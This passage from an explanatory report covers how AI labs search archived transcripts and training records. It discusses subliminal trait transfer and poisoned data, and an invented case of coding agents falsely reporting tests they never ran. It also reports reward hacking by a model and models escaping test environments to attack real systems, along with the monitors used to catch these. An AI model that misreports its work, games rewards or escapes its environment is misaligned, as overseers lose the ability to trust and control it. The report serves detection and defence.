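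The two arguments mostly concern different records, so they conflict less than they seem to. The largest searches after the 2026 incidents covered training and evaluation runs, which a lab can keep for years with little risk to users' privacy. For conversations, a lab could run its scanners before the deletion date and keep the counts. Under a similar policy from 2025, Anthropic could keep the text of conversations flagged for violating its rules for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. But a lab can use counts to answer only the questions it thought of before deleting the text. For example, a lab that had kept only a total for "goblin" could not later have split it by personality.

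### What outsiders get to see

Outsiders usually see only the transcripts that a developer or evaluator chooses to share. CAISI mentions commercial secrecy and non-public benchmarks as reasons to withhold transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues add privacy and the risk of contamination, in which later models train on published transcripts and learn the answers.

These concerns are legitimate, but few of them justify withholding everything. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, so others can check the work while the remaining tasks stay secret. Evaluators who can't publish any transcripts can still describe the settings they used and how they looked for cheating. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

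Access to transcripts is less useful if the developer chooses which ones an outsider reads. METR could tell that the early sets of transcripts it received from OpenAI were incomplete only because it had a copy of the agents' message board. An outsider without a similar check could ask for an index giving the date, model and task of every run, and choose a random sample from it, so that the developer no longer decides which runs are read. The index would reveal little that is secret. The outsider would still miss any runs that the developer had left out of the index by mistake.

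### Traits passed on through numbers

Even someone with every record can miss a signal that has no readable form. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They prompted GPT-4.1, the "teacher", to have a favourite animal or tree, collected output from it that consisted only of numbers, and trained a "student" model on that output. The student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

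Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher were also more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects some references to the traits may have survived the filtering. Cloud replies that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait.

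To test what carries the signal, Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often it was the first number in the teacher's replies. Students of the small Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. This rules out a message spread across several numbers as the main explanation in those models, though single numbers could still have associations. In OLMo, another family of open models, students acquired only 5% to 36% of the preference, so more of the signal was in the sequences.

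Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A toy model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, shows how this could let a trait pass from one to the other. The model's tendency to write a certain number is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Making the teacher like owls raises b to 1, which also raises its tendency to write the number to 1. The student then trains only to match that tendency. Because a and b contribute equally, training raises both to 0.5, which gives the student half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student's liking for owls had depended on a third weight instead, it would have learned the number and nothing about owls.

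In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Tang and colleagues measured how much this condition matters, using as controls students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
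| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually far weaker without one. Exceptions included a gain of 61.1 points between Pythia models that differed in both respects. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Developers often train a model on its own outputs or those of a close relative, so labs should ordinarily expect the stronger effect. GPT-5.5 learned to mention goblins from such data, but in that case OpenAI could search for the word.

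Researchers disagree about how easily the effect would occur in practice. Most experiments used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues produced the effect when training all the weights, but their model had 160 million parameters. Nief and colleagues mainly used models with 4 and 7 billion.

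The effect also depends heavily on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. An evaluator who used only the Qwen prompt would have missed the trait, and someone comparing the two results later could not explain the difference if the log omitted the system prompts.

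A trait that people can't read in the data may still be recoverable with the model's weights. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use the fact that a model predicts the teacher's numbers best when it has the teacher's original prompt. On numbers held out from the search, its average prediction error was 0.410 with that prompt and 0.523 with none. Their method, SALVE, looks for words that reduce the error:

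1. It adjusts 128 artificial tokens, which don't correspond to any words, until the model predicts the numbers well.
2. It puts these tokens where the system prompt would be and asks the model to repeat its system prompt.
3. It builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the four versions that best predict a sample of 256 training examples.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The best earlier method got seven right, and the other seven methods got none. SALVE even recovered the trait from some datasets that had not changed the student's behaviour. But it was less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by altering its activations instead of prompting it, and a more complicated trait might not fit into a few sentences. Outsiders can't use SALVE on a model whose weights are secret.

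Reviewers can also miss problems in text they can read. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can have a larger one when a developer adds clean data. A lab therefore can't clear a dataset by reading or scanning its examples one at a time. If it has doubts about old training data, it also has to test a model trained on the same mixture.

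## A procedure for re-examining archived data

Most of the searches described so far began by chance. Anthropic checked its old evaluations because OpenAI had published an incident, and OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because one researcher asked. A lab that wanted to search its records regularly would need a method and rules about when to use it.

### Seven steps and four principles

Much of the method comes from two guides published in 2026. Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps, mainly for people searching existing logs. Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles for using logs to check evaluations of agents.

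| Seven steps | Matching principle |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Define the purpose of the analysis | Choose what the analysis should establish: whether a score reflects ability, whether the ability carries over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous |
| 2. Organize the logs in a database | Confirm that the logs contain the essential parts of each run |
| 3. Explore the logs | Get reliable labels that people have checked |
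| 4. Refine the question | The same |
| 5. Develop a scanner | The same |
| 6. Validate the scanner | The same |
| 7. Use the results | Measure how the labels relate to outcomes |

Both guides tell reviewers to read transcripts before automating anything, to narrow a broad question into written criteria, and to compare the scanner's labels with people's. (Four researchers worked on both papers, so this agreement isn't independent evidence that the advice is right.)

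Kirgis and colleagues are stricter about the comparison with people's labels. When a scanner is revised, they recommend making the comparison on fresh transcripts whenever possible. In the other guide's running example, a scanner for refusals scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, using 400 labelled transcripts. The team then noticed agents that gave up by calling a task unsolvable, widened the definition of a refusal to include them, and compared the new version with the same labels.

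Both guides begin with a question somebody already has and don't explain where questions should come from. They cover transcripts but not training metrics, preference data or checkpoints. Dubois and colleagues advise reading some unflagged transcripts and creating artificial examples of rare behaviour, but they don't show how to use these to produce an estimate for a large archive, and they list the right number of labels as an open question. Neither guide specifies who in a company should act on a result.

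A reviewer can follow either guide with Inspect Scout, an open-source program for running scanners over transcripts. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* says the institute built it with the developer Meridian Labs, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* adds that CAISI helped design some features. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* recommends copying the relevant transcripts into a separate database so that the data stay the same throughout a project. It also recommends trying a new scanner on ten transcripts before running it on more.

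### An invented case: work that never happened

UK AISI says transcripts can reveal misreported progress. Suppose a lab has 2 million transcripts from the past year and suspects that its coding agents report work they never did, such as running tests. Its staff cost $100 an hour. Everything about this lab is invented except the prices it pays for AI models.

The lab first writes down how it will act on the result. If more than 0.5% of the transcripts contain a false report, it won't release its next model until that model passes a test for false reporting.

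Staff then take an inventory and find that 150,000 transcripts lack the results of tool calls, so nobody could tell whether a test ran. Another 50,000 runs crashed before the agent reported anything, which leaves 1.8 million transcripts to search. The lab lists the 150,000 as unsearchable, because counting them as clean would make the behaviour look rarer than it is.

Next, staff read 150 transcripts. They choose 50 at random and 50 that were either close to the step limit or suspiciously short for a success, two kinds that Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling. The last 50 are transcripts in which the agent's report contains the words "tests pass" but a keyword search finds no test command. Staff find no false reports in the random transcripts and nine in the last group. The other 41 transcripts in that group are just as useful because they show innocent reasons for the search to find no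 test command. Some agents had run the tests through a script with an unusual name, and others had handed them to a subagent with its own log.

From this reading, staff write a definition. A transcript counts only if all four conditions hold:

1. The agent states that it completed a specific action.
2. The action would have left a trace in the record.
3. The record, including any subagent's log, contains no such trace.
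4. The agent doesn't correct the statement before the run ends.

Two people separately apply the definition to the same 60 transcripts and disagree about eight. In most of those eight, the agent "checked" a file by opening it, so staff add a rule that opening a file counts as reading it but not as testing it.

For the first scan, a short program extracts each agent's report and a list of its commands, about 5,000 tokens per transcript. A small model, GPT-6 Luna, then flags any transcript whose report describes an action with no obvious matching command. It flags 90,000 transcripts, or 5%. The scan costs about $500, because OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists discounted rates for GPT-6 Luna of $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens.

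An AI judge then reads the 90,000 flagged transcripts in full, at about 30,000 tokens each. Following Dubois and colleagues' advice, it has to explain its reasoning and cite the relevant passages before giving a verdict. It confirms 12,000 of them. This costs about $2,900 with GPT-6.2 Sol, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Having the same judge read all 1.8 million transcripts would cost about $58,500, so the lab scans in two stages, as Anthropic did with its 481 million. The choice of judge affects the cost less than the number of transcripts read. Claude Opus 5 would cost about $7,300 for the same 90,000 at the batch rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026).

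To estimate recall, staff take 200 transcripts in which the agent ran a test and reported it, then delete the command and its result. This makes the report false but keeps its wording natural. The first scan flags 184 of these planted cases and the judge confirms 170 of those, for a recall of 85%. This estimate may be too high, since an agent that never ran a test might describe it more vaguely than one that did.

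The lab now freezes the definition, the scan and the judge. It then draws a held-out set of 2,800 previously unread transcripts at random from three groups. People label these transcripts in shuffled order without seeing the judge's decisions.

| Group | Transcripts | People read | False reports found | Estimated false reports (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, and confirmed by the judge | 12,000 | 400 | 320 | 9,600 (9,100 to 10,100) |
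| Flagged, but rejected by the judge | 78,000 | 400 | 8 | 1,560 (670 to 3,070) |
| Never flagged | 1,710,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 1,710 (210 to 6,200) |
| All | 1,800,000 | 2,800 | 330 | 12,870 (11,000 to 17,600) |

The final estimate is that 0.7% of the transcripts contain a false report, with a range of 0.6% to 1.0%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two cases among the 2,000 unflagged transcripts, because each represents 855 others. Reading 6,000 more would reduce the uncertainty by more than half but cost over $60,000. The lab doesn't need to do this, because the whole range is already above the 0.5% threshold it set at the start.

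The judge's count of 12,000 is close to the estimate, but only because its 2,400 false alarms nearly cancel the roughly 3,300 cases that the search missed. The lab could not have known this without people's labels. The labels also put recall at about 75%, lower than the planted cases suggested, though the range includes 85%. Planted cases were still useful because they tested the scan before the lab paid for 2,800 labels. For a behaviour found in one transcript in 100,000, they might be the only practical test, since 2,000 unflagged transcripts would almost certainly contain no examples.

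The last of Kirgis and colleagues' principles is to relate the labels to outcomes. Suppose about 4,000 of the false reports come from the 1 million runs that passed their tests (0.4%) and 8,900 from the 800,000 that failed (1.1%). The lab wants to know whether users can rely on what the agent tells them, so the higher rate among failed runs is worrying, because a false report does the most harm when the work has failed. The same figures would be fairly reassuring if the lab were asking whether false reports had inflated its benchmark scores, since most of them came from runs that earned no credit. The difference doesn't prove that failing makes an agent lie. Harder tasks could lead to more failures and also give the agent more steps to misreport.

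| Stage | Rough cost |
| --- | --- |
| Inventory and conversion to one format | $8,000 |
| First reading and definition | $4,000 |
| First scan | $500 |
| AI judge | $2,900 |
| Planted cases | $3,000 |
| 2,800 labels, at about six minutes each | $30,000 |
| Total | $48,400 |

The AI models account for only 7% of the total. The result describes last year's models, so it doesn't show whether the next one also makes false reports. To find out, the lab has to run that model on similar tasks and apply the same judge, as it promised at the start.

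### When to search again and who acts on the result

For its July 2026 review, Anthropic searched its old records because another lab had reported a failure, and it encouraged other labs to do the same. That review responded to a single event. A standing rule, which is still a proposal, could require someone to report within a week of any such disclosure whether the lab's records could contain the same failure and what a search found. Kirgis and colleagues propose a public registry of each benchmark's known faults, which labs could also use to decide which old scores to recheck.

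It is technically easy for METR to repeat a search when a better judge appears. METR's *Running Scout Scans* describes software that can scan every stored evaluation the user has permission to read, or a fixed list of up to 5 million transcripts. Repeating searches on a schedule is still only a proposal. Dubois and colleagues warn that a scanner needs new validation whenever the model behind it changes. Old labels make this validation much cheaper, and CAISI recommends storing them for this purpose. In the invented case, testing a new judge on all 2,800 labelled transcripts would cost about $90, compared with $30,000 for the labels themselves.

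Dubois and colleagues recommend open-ended reading at the start of each analysis. Setting aside time for it between analyses is a proposal, but probably a good one, since nobody can scan for a behaviour they haven't thought of. Someone who reads 20 random transcripts a week will read 1,040 in a year. That gives them a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour found in at least 0.3% of transcripts, but less than a 50% chance for one found in 0.06%. They also have to recognize the behaviour. Random reading can therefore uncover common problems that nobody has named, but it will miss most rare ones.

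Labs also need a record of the searches that found nothing. Anthropic published one such result in August 2026, reporting that its monitors had found no case of a model breaking through the company's own isolation tools. A proposed register would list every search, whether or not it found anything, with its question, definition, records covered and estimated recall. The recall estimate would help labs decide which searches to repeat, since a search with 50% recall is worth repeating with a better judge and one with 98% recall may not be. Inspect Scout already saves some of this information, including the scanner's version and the exact version of the code.

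A reviewer can easily be wrong about which records a scan covered. By default, Inspect Scout continues after an error and marks the scan as incomplete, but Meridian Labs notes that the user can then choose to ignore the errors and mark it complete. METR's software is stricter when given a fixed list of transcripts, and stops if it can't scan all of them. When METR scans everything, the software lists the evaluations it left out because they had not finished importing. Neither safeguard would detect runs that never reached the database.

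The best documented rules for release decisions cover severe risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps this arrangement. False progress reports might not count as a severe risk, so a lab could find them and have nobody clearly responsible for deciding what to do. A lab could name the person responsible and set the threshold before the search begins, as the invented lab did with its 0.5%. This too is a proposal, but it would mean nobody has to argue about the threshold in the week of a launch.

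Training records have already led a lab to stop work. In February 2026, Anthropic saw that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a sign of reward hacking. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults. Both decisions delayed development, so a company can put such evidence ahead of its schedule when someone has the authority to act on it.

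Outside review is documented in two forms, reading transcripts and reviewing a lab's report. OpenAI let METR read transcripts after the Hugging Face incident. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an independent one by METR. For a later risk report, Anthropic made the redacted passages available to an internal team, planned to show them to some external reviewers, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Reviewing a report is a weaker check than reading the transcripts behind it. For a routine search, a lab could have its labels checked without hosting an outside group in its offices for six days. It could give an outsider its definition and a random few hundred of the transcripts it had labelled, with the labels removed, then publish how often the outsider's labels matched its own.

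An outside organization that works with several labs also risks using one lab's model to scan a competitor's transcripts. METR's software checks which scanner models may read each private model's transcripts. If no scanner model is permitted for an evaluation, the scan won't start until the user adds a suitable one or excludes that evaluation.

### The case for live monitoring and new tests instead

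For some purposes, a lab would clearly do better to put the same effort into live monitoring or new tests. A search of old records can't prevent the incidents recorded in them. Anthropic's models attacked real systems in April 2026, and the company found out in July. It has since deployed a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

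New tests are better than archived data for finding causes. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to the incidents, so it trained a model on 80 environments that other models had exploited or that reviewers had judged exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models misbehaved to the same degree. Searching old transcripts could not have shown this effect, because ordinary training runs differ in too many ways at once.

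But the experiment also depended on old records. Anthropic knew which environments to use because its monitors and reviewers had already identified them. Old records are the only place to look for a failure nobody had thought of when the runs took place. A live monitor follows the instructions it had at the time, and a new test shows what a model does now, in situations somebody has designed. A lab can't use either to find out whether last spring's agents were already misleading users, or how many users might need to be told.

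Safety monitoring appears to cost far more than searching archived records, though the costs are hard to compare. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20% during development. For a lab that spends $1 billion on development computing, 20% would pay for about 4,000 searches like the hypothetical one. Monitoring could still be better value, since blocking a single break-in could be worth more than any number of accurate counts. The difference in cost suggests that monitoring and searching seldom compete for money. They do compete for people who can read transcripts well, and the hypothetical search takes about 450 hours of staff time, or eleven weeks for one person.

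A lab that runs dangerous evaluations without live monitoring should spend those eleven weeks setting up live monitoring first. After that, the argument against searching old records is much weaker, partly because a scanner built for the archive can also check new runs. The invented lab could use its scanner to check each agent's report before the user reads it, for about a fifth of a cent per report. One in five of the scanner's warnings would be wrong, and it would miss about a quarter of the false reports.
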